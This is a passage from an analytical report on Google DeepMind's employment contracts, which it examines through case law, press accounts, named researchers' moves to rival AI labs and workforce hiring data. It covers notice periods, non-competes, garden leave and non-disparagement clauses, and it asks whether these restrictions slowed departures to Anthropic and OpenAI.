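A researcher who joins Anthropic's London office needs no new visa if they already have the right to work for it in the UK, and their family doesn't have to move. But California's law gives them almost no protection. In *Poer v FTI Consulting*, a remote worker in Nevada pointed to his Californian clients and his access to a Californian office. Smith and colleagues report that a federal judge in California still applied Maryland law, which his contract specified, because the dispute had no real connection to California. A job in London would have even less connection to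 the state.

Moving to California after resigning could remove the non-compete in practice, but the researcher would still have to serve their notice to DeepMind. Without set-off, someone with six months' notice and a six-month non-compete could then wait six months instead of twelve. If set-off has already cancelled the non-compete, moving saves no time. Someone with twelve months' notice and no non-compete might also gain nothing. It is untested whether a Californian judge would treat a long English notice period on full pay as a void restraint.

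A visa can also take longer than the restriction. The H-1B, the usual work visa for skilled staff, has an annual cap and a lottery, and Tesla failed to get one for Pellerey. A researcher with a strong record might qualify for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. If the application took six months, a six-month non-compete might expire before the researcher could start work in California, and the legal argument would not matter.

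Transferring to Google in California before resigning gives the strongest legal position, but it takes longest and Google has to agree to it. An employee who lives and works in the state can cancel a contract term that requires disputes to be heard elsewhere or removes the protection of California law, unless their own lawyer negotiated it. But the old London contract, including its non-compete, may continue if Google only seconds the researcher to California. If the transfer ends that contract, the non-compete period may start on that date, depending on the wording, so the researcher would want Google to cancel the old restrictions in writing. An L-1 visa, which covers transfers within a company, would not allow the researcher to work for Anthropic, so they would need a different visa to move there.

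Both routes through California are harder for someone who has to consider a partner's career or children's schooling. Leaving the family in London for a few months could weaken the claim to have moved. When Foxton decided that Gagliardi still lived in England, the undisputed facts included a rented house in London and three children at school there.

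## What staff and Google have said about the contracts

Most of what the public knows about the terms for leaving Google DeepMind comes from a few former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider in April 2025. According to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, a German summary of that report, two of them said six-month non-competes were common at the lab, even for individual staff who had worked on Gemini. Some senior researchers had year-long agreements. Google kept paying people until their non-competes ended.

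It is unclear how many former employees spoke, because heise, TechSpot and TechRepublic don't give a total. TechSpot mentions seniority and role as factors in the length of a clause, while heise mentions length of service and importance to the company. The year of paid idleness described in headlines was the maximum, and six months seems to have been more common.

### A complaint from Microsoft

Business Insider's report followed a public complaint by Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director. On 26 March 2025 he wrote on X that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice period and non-compete. He called the contracts an abuse of power and told staff not to sign them. He also urged unhappy employees to complain to Koray Kavukcuoglu, then only the chief technology officer, and Douglas Eck, a senior research director, and described both as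 sympathetic, according to TechSpot.

De Freitas was a vice-president of AI at Microsoft when he wrote this. Microsoft competes with Google for the same researchers, and TechRepublic names it among the companies that the clauses kept people from joining, so he stood to gain if DeepMind staff stopped signing. But he was also well placed to hear about the problem, because people wrote to him partly in the hope that he could hire them. One message a week would be about fifty a year, a lot for a London office of roughly 1,000 people. However, he may not have meant the figure literally, and he did not say how long the messages had been arriving.

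He also mentioned that some people asked him for a job because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted. Some of the people who wrote to him may therefore have wanted an outside offer to bargain with and had no firm plan to leave. A non-compete weakens that tactic, since Google has less reason to match an offer that the person cannot take up for a year. If this happens often, the clauses hold down the pay and rank of people who never resign, an effect that would not show up in a count of departures.

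Google defended the contracts but did not dispute what former staff had said about how long the non-competes lasted. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the contracts were in line with market standards and that, given the sensitivity of the work, "we use noncompetes selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The phrase "legitimate interests" comes from the English legal test for whether a non-compete is enforceable.

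"Selectively" could mean that only some contracts contain a non-compete, or that most do and Google enforces it against only some leavers. The second practice would affect many more people, because employees who can't tell in advance whether Google will enforce the clause have to plan as if it will.

Whether the contracts meet "market standards" depends on which market they are compared with. London trading firms impose twelve-month restrictions on senior staff, and TechSpot compares DeepMind's terms with those of hedge funds. Anthropic and OpenAI hire from the same pool of researchers as DeepMind, but they are based in California, which does not enforce non-competes.

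### Notice, non-compete and pay

The published accounts agree that the non-competes last six to twelve months but differ on what happens during that time. Nolan (June 2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that engineers drew their normal salaries throughout.

| Account | Length of the restriction | What it calls the period | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | Often six months on projects such as Gemini, up to a year for senior researchers | Non-compete, with garden leave during it | Some employees |
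| TechRepublic | Up to a year | Non-compete, and a full year of garden leave for some senior researchers | Those on garden leave |
| heise | Six months common, a year for senior researchers | Non-compete after leaving Google | Everyone under a non-compete |
| Nolan | Six to twelve months | Non-compete | Everyone under a non-compete |

The first three of these four sources rely on Business Insider, so they are not independent of one another. The fourth says only that Google "reportedly" enforces the clauses, and it may rely on Business Insider too.

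Garden leave ends when the job ends, which is when a non-compete begins, so the two cannot overlap. At least three arrangements would fit what the former staff described. If a senior researcher's restriction is "a year", it could be a year-long non-compete after three months' notice, for a total wait of fifteen months. It could also be six months' notice spent at home followed by a six-month non-compete, or a year's notice with no non-compete, and in both cases the wait is twelve months.

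The first arrangement, in which the notice period is added to the non-compete, has slightly more support. heise counts the non-compete from when someone leaves Google, and de Freitas complained about notice periods and non-competes as separate things. If the two do add up, "up to a year" understates the time between resigning and starting at a rival. But none of the four accounts gives the length of a notice period or mentions set-off, so the true figure could be several months higher or no higher.

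Google chooses to pay people during a non-compete, although English law does not require it. In Germany, heise explains, an employer has to pay for a non-compete to be binding. By paying, Google removes the most sympathetic objection to these clauses, that they leave people without an income. Paying for every month of a restriction also gives Google a reason not to impose it on people who know nothing sensitive, which would fit the claim that it uses non-competes selectively.

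Someone on "normal salary" may still receive much less than their normal pay, because shares make up a large part of what a senior AI researcher earns and usually stop vesting when employment ends. A hypothetical researcher might earn a salary of £200,000 and another £300,000 a year in shares. Twelve months of garden leave could be worth the full £500,000 if the shares kept vesting, while twelve months of a non-compete on salary alone would be worth £200,000. None of the accounts covers what happened to shares, which could matter more to someone deciding whether to resign than whether the wait is nine months or twelve.

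### The July 2026 claim and what had changed by then

Reporting from July 2026 apparently went further than the 2025 accounts and said that the contracts were slowing moves to American rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the original article nor a second-hand version with new witnesses has been found, so for now the claim about DeepMind rests on what former staff said in 2025. *Non-compete clauses are restraining Britain's talent market* (Barboni, 2026), an opinion piece also published that July, argues that Britain should ban non-competes so that companies there can have a senior recruit at their desk within weeks, as American companies can. It is about British hiring and contains no testimony from DeepMind.

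Kavukcuoglu, whom de Freitas had recommended as someone sympathetic to talk to, now runs the lab day to day. He has far more power to shorten the restrictions than he had in 2025, though there is no public sign that he has done so.

Google's competitive position had also worsened. De Freitas opened his 2025 post by congratulating DeepMind on its impressive new models. Nolan reported that by August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A laboratory that has fallen behind in coding has fewer coding secrets that Anthropic would want. DeepMind may still have plenty to protect elsewhere, such as how it trains models on Google's own chips.

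When DeepMind staff spoke to the press again in 2026, they did not mention contracts among the reasons for departures. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, interviewed three current and two former employees, some of whom may also have spoken to her for her earlier article. They cited money, morale and the lab's turn from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google.

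This is weaker evidence against the July claim than it looks, because the interviewees were explaining why people had left. A non-compete is a reason to stay, or to leave later, so anyone it had kept at Google would not have been among those departures.

### Does a year away make a researcher unhirable?

The former employee who asked who would sign somebody "for starting in a year" added that a year is "forever in AI". TechSpot reports a more specific complaint, that some staff had missed out on jobs because start-ups wouldn't wait months for them. That is easy to believe, because a start-up with ten employees and eighteen months of cash can't leave an important post empty for a year.

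Some start-up founders say the same. In September 2026 twenty founders signed an open letter, published by Inherent Labs, a company founded by DeepMind alumni, that opposed non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. The founders are not neutral, because they want cheaper and faster hiring, but they know which candidates they have turned down.

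The complaint is less convincing when the new employer is Anthropic or OpenAI, since both recruit constantly and can hold a place open. John Jumper, who was based in London, left for Anthropic in June 2026. However, an employer will make allowances for a Nobel laureate that it would not make for a researcher three years out of university.

The speed of AI progress gives one measure of how much a researcher misses in a year. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(w/3.6) over a wait of w months,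 which is about threefold in six months, tenfold in a year and eighteenfold in fifteen months.

If a researcher left when the best models could handle a two-hour programming task, on this trend the best models could handle a twenty-hour one by the time the researcher returned. Much of the daily work would also have changed, because the team would be giving AI agents whole experiments instead of fragments of code. An employer therefore has a reason to prefer a candidate who can start next month over that researcher.

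But the time horizon measures models, and a person's knowledge does not go out of date at the same rate. Someone on garden leave can read new papers and use every publicly available model. They do miss the unpublished work inside the leading companies, but so do university researchers, whom AI companies hire all the time. So "unhirable" is too strong, though someone could well lose a particular job or a better offer because of a year away.

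Google can use METR's figure to support its own side, because secrets that become outdated this quickly are most valuable during the months a non-compete covers. A former Google employee quoted by TechSpot made much the same point about the mood of the industry, saying that people feel "being six months ahead or a year ahead could make all the difference".

The benefit of a longer wait depends on how quickly secrets lose value, as a rough calculation shows. If a secret's value halves every h months after the researcher loses access to it, a wait of w months deprives the rival of a share 1 − 2^(−w/h) of the secret's total remaining value. If secrets lose half their value every 3.6 months, as fast as time horizons double, a six-month wait removes about 69% of the value and a twelve-month wait about 90%. The second six months add only 21 percentage points but take just as much of the researcher's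 time. If the value halves every twelve months instead, a six-month wait removes only 29% and a twelve-month wait 50%, so Google has a better case for the longer clause.

Nobody has measured h, and it surely differs between a list of failed experiments and the design of a new chip. One hint of Google's view comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan says the embargo was meant to stop competitors from benefiting. If Google is willing to publish a technique after six months, a twelve-month ban on a person who knows it looks excessive. Researchers also know things Google never intends to publish, which is some justification for a longer ban on the leaders of a Gemini training team but much less for one on a junior member.

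The argument that AI research moves quickly therefore supports a short restriction better than a long one. It also strengthens the case for garden leave, because a researcher's knowledge starts to go out of date only when they lose access to the company's work.

### Lifetime silence and the union vote

In November 2026, DeepMind employees objected to another term in their contracts, a non-disparagement clause that bars them from sharing negative opinions about the company for life. UK staff had checked their contracts for the clause after two researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it, according to a Washington Post report cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling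 the Public the Truth*. One of them thought even an unenforceable clause would serve "to basically intimidate people", which is also a common objection to non-competes. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). By December it was also looking at amending existing contracts, Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. IBTimes UK describes the change for new hires as an end to "post-employment restrictions", which could include non-competes, but the dispute was about criticism and Google's reported response does not mention non-competes.

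The union campaign in London does not appear to be seeking changes to notice periods or non-competes. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the state conciliation service. When Steinhorn spoke to two organisers at the start of December, staff were due to vote soon, and a majority would let the union negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers wanted a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, above all on automated killing and surveillance. Google says a union could bargain only over hours and holiday pay. If that is correct, the union could not negotiate notice periods or non-competes unless Google agreed to discuss them. The organisers still have an indirect interest in these terms, because they believe their leverage comes from how hard they are to replace, and a threat to leave carries less weight when the person making it can't join a competitor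 for months.

### Gaps in the testimony

The non-disparagement clause may partly explain why nearly everyone who has described the non-competes did so anonymously. A former employee who publicly called the terms unfair could be breaching a lifelong promise. Whistleblowing law protects people who report dangers or crimes, but it would not normally cover a complaint about the length of one's own non-compete. The shortage of named critics is therefore a poor guide to how staff feel. So are the anonymous complaints, because people who enjoyed six months off with pay have little reason to contact a journalist.

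Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the lab's military work, shared its employment agreement for researchers when she left. Steinhorn describes only the non-disparagement clause, not the notice period, the length of any non-compete or the rules on pay and set-off. Even those details would show the terms only for people with the same version, since former staff in 2025 described terms that varied with rank and project.

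There is no public count of the people affected. The word "common", attributed to two former employees, and Google's word "selectively" could each apply to a hundred London staff or five hundred. Google has not published how many of its London contracts contain a non-compete or how often it has held people to one. No one has said on the record that they turned down a job at Anthropic or OpenAI because of the wait.

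## How long named researchers took to start elsewhere

If Google holds London researchers to restrictions of six or twelve months, there should be a delay between the date they leave and the date they start elsewhere. But of six prominent people whose departures became public in 2026, only David Silver has made both moves on publicly known dates, and he went to his own start-up.

### The known dates

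The gap in this table is the time between a person's last day at Google and their first day in the new job. Cells are blank where dates do not appear to be public.

| Name | Place of work | New employer | Move became public | Last day at Google | First day in new job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | London | Anthropic | 19 June 2026 | | | |
| Jonas Adler | London | Anthropic | 24 June 2026 | | | |
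| Alexander Pritzel | London | Anthropic | 24 June 2026 | | | |
| David Silver | London | Ineffable Intelligence | 30 January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026, as director | Under a month |
| Noam Shazeer | California | OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | | | |
| Jeff Dean | California | Discovery Loop | 5 August 2026 | | | |

Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, wrote on X on a Wednesday that he would join OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026). Jumper announced his move to Anthropic that Friday, and *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reported it the same day. Adler and Pritzel's plans became public through a Bloomberg report, which *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (The Next Web, 2026) relayed. The two may not have resigned by then.

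The date of an announcement is not a reliable guide to when someone resigned, because people can announce a move on the day they give notice, on their last day, or at any time in between. Jumper wrote that he had "decided to leave", and his LinkedIn page still listed him as a DeepMind vice-president that day. This suggests he was still an employee, though many people are slow to update LinkedIn.

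It is also unclear whether the three London researchers had started at Anthropic by early December. The Next Web's late-July article *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* describes them as "now at" the company. If that was literally true, Jumper started within about six weeks of his announcement. But the article's timing is unreliable, because it also says AlphaFold's Nobel Prize came less than a year earlier, when the gap was about 21 months. In August, Nolan wrote only that the three had recently left to join Anthropic, which could mean that they had started work there or were still waiting to start.

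It is too early to infer much from the missing start dates. Jumper made his announcement on 19 June, five and a half months before 5 December. If he resigned that day, a six-month wait would prevent him from starting until 19 December, and a twelve-month wait until June 2027.

Adler and Pritzel's start dates would be the most useful to have. Both were important contributors to Gemini, and Adler worked on Google's AI coding effort, according to The Next Web, so Google would have an obvious reason to hold them to the six-month non-competes that former staff described. If either of them had started work at Anthropic by the end of July, Google probably released them early or never had a long restriction to enforce, unless they had resigned months before the news came out.

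### What Jumper's break could mean

*Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jumper said he would take some time to recharge before starting at Anthropic. After nearly nine years at DeepMind, he may simply have wanted a holiday. He could also have been on garden leave or waiting for a non-compete to expire. An outsider would see the same gap between the announcement and the start date in all three cases.

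Three invented histories would all fit his public statements:

- He resigned months earlier, worked through his notice, and finished in June with no non-compete. He rests for a month and starts in July.
- He resigned in March and finished on 19 June. A six-month non-compete keeps him out until 19 December.
- He resigned on 19 June with three months' notice and a six-month non-compete. Without set-off, he starts in March 2027.

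His wording is little help in deciding between these explanations. Someone whose contract kept them from working might still call the time off a rest, because that is more polite to the old employer and less awkward for the new one. Both explanations can also be true, since someone who has to wait six months may be glad to rest for the first two months.

The break shows that Anthropic was willing to hire him without an immediate start. Both companies confirmed the move, and a DeepMind spokesperson wished him well, so there was no sign of a public dispute. He could still have been under a non-compete, since employers and employees usually settle such terms privately, and a company can be friendly to someone while holding them to their contract.

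If Jumper's employment ended in June and he was free to start at Anthropic the next day, he chose to take the break. If Google was still paying his salary in August, he was probably on garden leave, although former staff have said that Google also pays people during non-competes. A start date exactly six or twelve months after his last day would suggest a non-compete.

### Silver's company records

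Silver's dates are public because British companies have to report their directors to Companies House, the official business register. The register does not list ordinary employees, so it can't supply the missing dates for people who joined Anthropic.

Ineffable Intelligence was formed on 19 November 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set it up. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, found from the official records that Silver became a director only in January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind. A month later Rose no longer had significant control of the shares, and in July he stepped down as a director. A company spokesperson described Rose as a friend who had helped Silver get the business running.

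The company therefore existed for about two months before Silver joined its board. This gap does not show that he worked for it while Google still employed him, since a careful founder might well ask a friend to run the company until the old job ended. The register does not record what Silver was doing in those weeks or whether he was on leave.

The records make it unlikely that Google held Silver to a long non-compete covering Ineffable after his job ended. A six-month clause starting in January would have kept him out until July, but he was a director within weeks. Perhaps he had no non-compete, or it did not cover this kind of start-up. Set-off for any time on garden leave might have used it up, or Google might have agreed not to enforce it.

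A gap of under a month also leaves out Silver's notice period and any garden leave within it, so he may have waited a few weeks or many months after resigning.

Kahn reports that four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined him by September: Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh. Their dates of leaving DeepMind are not public either. Czarnecki had another job in between, as Fortune still described him on 27 August as chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental. A job like this can hide a non-compete, because a researcher barred from one company could spend the year at another and then move, leaving no gap in their CV. Nothing suggests that Czarnecki did so.

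### Two leavers in California

Shazeer's start date is also missing, so he can't yet be compared with the London researchers. He lives in Palo Alto, where an ordinary employee's non-compete is void, and he announced a move to a direct rival in the same week as Jumper. A short gap between jobs for him and a long one for Jumper would suggest, though not prove, that non-compete rules affected the timing.

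Shazeer left Google in 2021 to run a start-up, Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, along with key members of his team and their technology. California allows non-competes when someone sells a business, so he might be one of the few people there whom a non-compete could bind. That would depend on the terms of the deal, which are private, and on whether a court would treat it as a sale. He may also have been due large payments for staying a certain time, which would affect when he chose to leave.

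Dean is even less useful as a comparison, because he left with Google's support. He left to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, though some web pages wrongly say he joined Anthropic. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the company's cloud computing, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) gives the same account and adds that Dean's colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him.

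An employer can always waive a non-compete, and a company that invests in a former employee's start-up has little reason to keep him from working there. Dean could have started immediately even if he had worked in London under Google's strictest contract. Including him in a list of fast California moves would therefore exaggerate the difference between California and London.

### The problem with famous leavers

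Three of DeepMind's best-known scientists in London chose Anthropic within a week of one another, which refutes the strongest version of the claim, that the contracts stop researchers from leaving for American rivals. The three may still have had to wait before starting.

The cases include only researchers who left, so they can't show how many stayed because of the restrictions. Suppose Anthropic makes offers to twenty London researchers, three of them famous, and holds the famous researchers' jobs open for as long as necessary. Seven of the other seventeen turn the offer down when they work out how long they would have to wait. Journalists write only about the famous three, who all left, so a reader concludes that the restrictions deterred nobody, even though they deterred seven of the twenty.

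The press follows few of the researchers who leave DeepMind. For example, The Next Web reports that nearly a quarter of the original AlphaFold paper's authors have left, but it names only the three who went to Anthropic. The others may have taken longer to start new jobs, or gone to employers that no non-compete would cover.

Famous researchers may also get better terms when they leave than someone three years into their career, who has much less to bargain with. Google has reasons to avoid suing a Nobel laureate whose work it still celebrates, and it might shorten his restriction if he promises not to recruit former colleagues or work on certain projects. It also has business reasons to stay on good terms with some leavers, since it sells computing power to both Silver's company and Dean's.

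Fame could also make the wait longer, though. Former staff said senior researchers got the year-long restrictions, and English judges are more willing to uphold a long clause against someone who knows more. Google might release a junior researcher after a month because enforcing the clause isn't worth the salary. So we can't safely assume that the typical London leaver waits either more or less time than Jumper.

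### A better comparison

The most informative evidence would be waiting times for researchers in London and California who had the same seniority, worked on the same kind of project, resigned in the same year and joined the same few rivals. Teams that work on Gemini in both places would be good to compare because their members know many of the same secrets.

Even then, a longer wait in London would not all be due to non-competes. British employees often have longer notice periods than Americans, whichever job they are going to. To allow for this, a researcher could also look at people who left for universities or other employers that do not compete with Google. Let L be the typical waiting time in London and K the typical one in California. The extra delay for people joining rivals is then:

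(L for rivals − K for rivals) − (L for others − K for others)

Suppose London staff wait nine months to join a rival and four to join a university, while Californian staff wait one month to join a rival and two to join a university. London staff then wait eight months longer than Californian staff to join a rival and two months longer to join a university, so the result is six months. This would include the effect of the non-compete and of any other way in which Google is stricter with London staff who join rivals, such as refusing to shorten their notice.

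Google has the researchers' resignation dates and their new employers have their start dates, but none of these companies has published them. LinkedIn profiles usually give only the month in which a job began and ended. Someone on garden leave is still employed, so a profile that lists the official dates would not show the wait caused by a long notice period. A confidential survey of when people resigned, stopped work and started the new job would provide much better data.

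The survey would also have to include people who are still waiting. Suppose ten researchers resign in June, and five can start new jobs after one month while the other five must wait twelve. Anyone who studies only those at work by December will find an average wait of one month, when the true average is six and a half. Those still waiting should be counted as having waited at least six months, and statisticians have standard methods for using such incomplete figures.

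## What workforce data show about departures

Showing what happens to ordinary researchers requires data on more than a handful of famous leavers. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks skilled workers, produced the most detailed analysis in August 2026. It used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers and executives, so its figures may not include some of the year's best-known leavers.

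### Zeki's figures

Nolan reported that DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for every one who left. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

The ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company is growing as well as how likely its staff are to leave, so the fall from 12 to 2 does not mean that DeepMind researchers became six times as likely to leave. If a share a of the staff leave in a year and headcount grows by g, the company must hire g + a, so the ratio is 1 + g/a. If 3% of staff leave every year, for example, the ratio is 12 when headcount grows by 33% and 2 when it grows by 3%. Growth also helps to explain Anthropic's ratio of 22, since its research and engineering headcount has been rising by about 152% a year, compared with 27%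 at DeepMind.

The starting ratio of 12 may be unusual too. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which had many of its staff in California. If Zeki counted as new hires the Brain staff who changed the employer on their online profiles, the ratio for that quarter is too high. The latest figure is provisional because Zeki compiled its data before the third quarter of 2026 ended.

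Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three American rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). DeepMind's contracts therefore did not keep most of its departing researchers from joining American rivals, though they could have delayed some or discouraged others in London from resigning.

Zeki also measured DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. This figure measures hiring, so it cannot show whether DeepMind's contracts discourage people from leaving. It also does not prove that DeepMind hired fewer people, because DeepMind's share would have fallen as far if its hiring had stayed level while total hiring in the region grew to 2.6 times its earlier level.

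DeepMind was probably hiring more specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, than it was losing. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, which Nolan calls a net loss. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it would lose 19 of these specialists in 100 departures and gain 31 from 200 arrivals. The new hires may have been less experienced than the people they replaced.

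### SignalFire's earlier figures

SignalFire (2025), an American venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to measure what share of new employees stayed for two years. DeepMind kept 78% of them, Anthropic 80%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

DeepMind's higher retention rate than OpenAI's is consistent with non-competes discouraging people from leaving. But Anthropic's rate was slightly higher still in California, where non-competes are void, so a lab can evidently keep its staff without them. Anthropic was also too new to have many long-serving employees, so SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left new AI labs out of its figures on long-term retention.

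A long notice period can also make retention look better than it is. Someone who resigns after 20 months with six months' notice is still an employee at two years, so they count as retained even if they have spent the last four months on garden leave.

SignalFire also found that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios do not show how many people moved, and they depend partly on company size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, five would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to DeepMind. SignalFire accepts that DeepMind's size explains some of the imbalance. Even so, a year before the departures of June 2026, Anthropic was clearly gaining more engineers from DeepMind than it lost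 to it, despite DeepMind's non-competes.

SignalFire's figures are hard to reconcile with Zeki's. Keeping 78% of new employees for two years means losing about 12% of them a year. If DeepMind had lost staff at that rate across the whole lab in 2023, Zeki's ratio of 12 hires for every leaver would have more than doubled the lab's size that year. Long-serving staff probably left less often than new ones, but the mismatch is another reason to suspect that the merger inflated Zeki's figure for 2023.

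### How waiting time distorts the figures

Someone who resigns today may not start at a rival for six months or a year, so arrivals at Anthropic this month partly reflect decisions people made months ago. Suppose 20 DeepMind researchers want to join rivals in June, and ten can start at once. The table shows what an analyst would find under different outcomes for the other ten.

| The other ten | Resignations in June | At rivals by August | At rivals by the end of December |
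|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait six months | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Decide to stay at DeepMind | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to universities | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In August, the analyst would find ten people at rivals whether the contracts had delayed the other ten, deterred them from resigning or sent them to universities. By the end of December, the total would be the same as without the contracts if they had only delayed people, but half as large if they had deterred the other ten from resigning.

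The number of recorded departures also depends on whether people wait on garden leave or under a non-compete. If the ten who have to wait are on garden leave, they are still DeepMind employees, and a database will probably show only ten departures in August. If their jobs have ended and they are waiting for a non-compete to expire, it should show 20. If DeepMind hired 40 people over the same period, its ratio of arrivals to departures would be 4 with garden leave and 2 with non-competes, even though 20 people resigned in both cases.

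Non-compete waiting periods can also make rivals' share of departures look too small. Suppose 100 people leave DeepMind in a year, 60 for rivals and 40 for jobs that no non-compete covers. If 20 of the 60 are still waiting, an analyst who counts only people who have started new jobs will find that rivals took 40 out of 80, or 50%, when the true figure is 60%. Zeki's 25% figure for Anthropic would be too low if Zeki counted leavers this way.

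These errors are largest when resignations are rising quickly. If resignations double every six months and everyone has to wait six months before joining a rival, the number starting at rivals will always be half the number resigning. Zeki's August data may therefore have missed many who resigned in early summer.

Profile data are also delayed because people are slow to update their profiles and data companies check each profile only from time to time, according to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 58 days between checks in Revelio's data on American LinkedIn users. Revelio tries to correct for late updates by estimating how many recent moves have yet to appear, but this would not identify people on garden leave, whose profiles correctly show them as employees.

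Some employers insist that the profiles of people on garden leave show they are still employed. In *Mr A Falkner v Shred Station Limited*, a British employment tribunal case, a man starting four months' garden leave posted on LinkedIn that he had lost his job and was looking for another. The company asked him to remove the post because he was still an employee, and he did.

### The reasons staff give for leaving

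DeepMind staff have given several explanations for the departures that are unrelated to notice periods or non-competes, including money. An employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", meaning companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that had not yet sold shares to the public. Meta and Microsoft were instead offering people large amounts of cash. Google had already raised some researchers' pay when Meta was bidding for them. Google told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies.

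Others were frustrated at falling behind in coding. Three engineers blamed this for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three release dates by August. One of them thought the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Google admitted it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

The effort to catch up has exhausted some of the people involved. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Google answered that AI was an intensely competitive field, and pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work.

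Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as it tightened its rules on publishing research. The new rules included the six-month embargo on some papers and made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said in 2025 that it was still committed to publication. These limits would better explain a move to a university than a move to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep much of their research secret.

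Defence contracts are another cause. In April 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider, and several people resigned publicly over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). OpenAI signed a similar agreement, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Someone who left Google over military work had a good reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI, which may explain part of the gap between their shares of DeepMind's leavers. Nolan quotes a promise from Google to negotiate in good faith with the unions that staff turned to after the deal, but no defence of the deal itself.

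These pressures could affect researchers in both London and California, and together they could hide any effect of the contracts. Google did not respond when Nolan asked about Zeki's findings.

### The shift of authority to California

One complaint, that the August 2026 change of leadership moved power to California, applies mainly to London. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis gave staff the details on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis would chair DeepMind, become Alphabet's chief scientist and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. DeepMind would have no new chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu would run it as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

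Observers disagreed about how much this changed. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) treated it as a transfer of leadership from London. Peers's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argued that it meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's message supports Peers on this point, since he wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been looking after the Gemini models for some time.

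One engineer told Nolan that many colleagues were upset about Hassabis's exit and about DeepMind becoming less separate from Alphabet. Google disputes that power is moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. It also said Jeff Dean's departure, made public the same day, was unrelated.

The announcement came after the June departures, so it cannot have caused them. But employees had been hearing rumours for months of a shift to California, and one engineer said that managers who used to report to Hassabis had gradually been moving to other bosses. Some people may have left London because they expected the change. If so, the shift was increasing departures while non-competes may have been reducing them, and the two effects could partly cancel out in the data.

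### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

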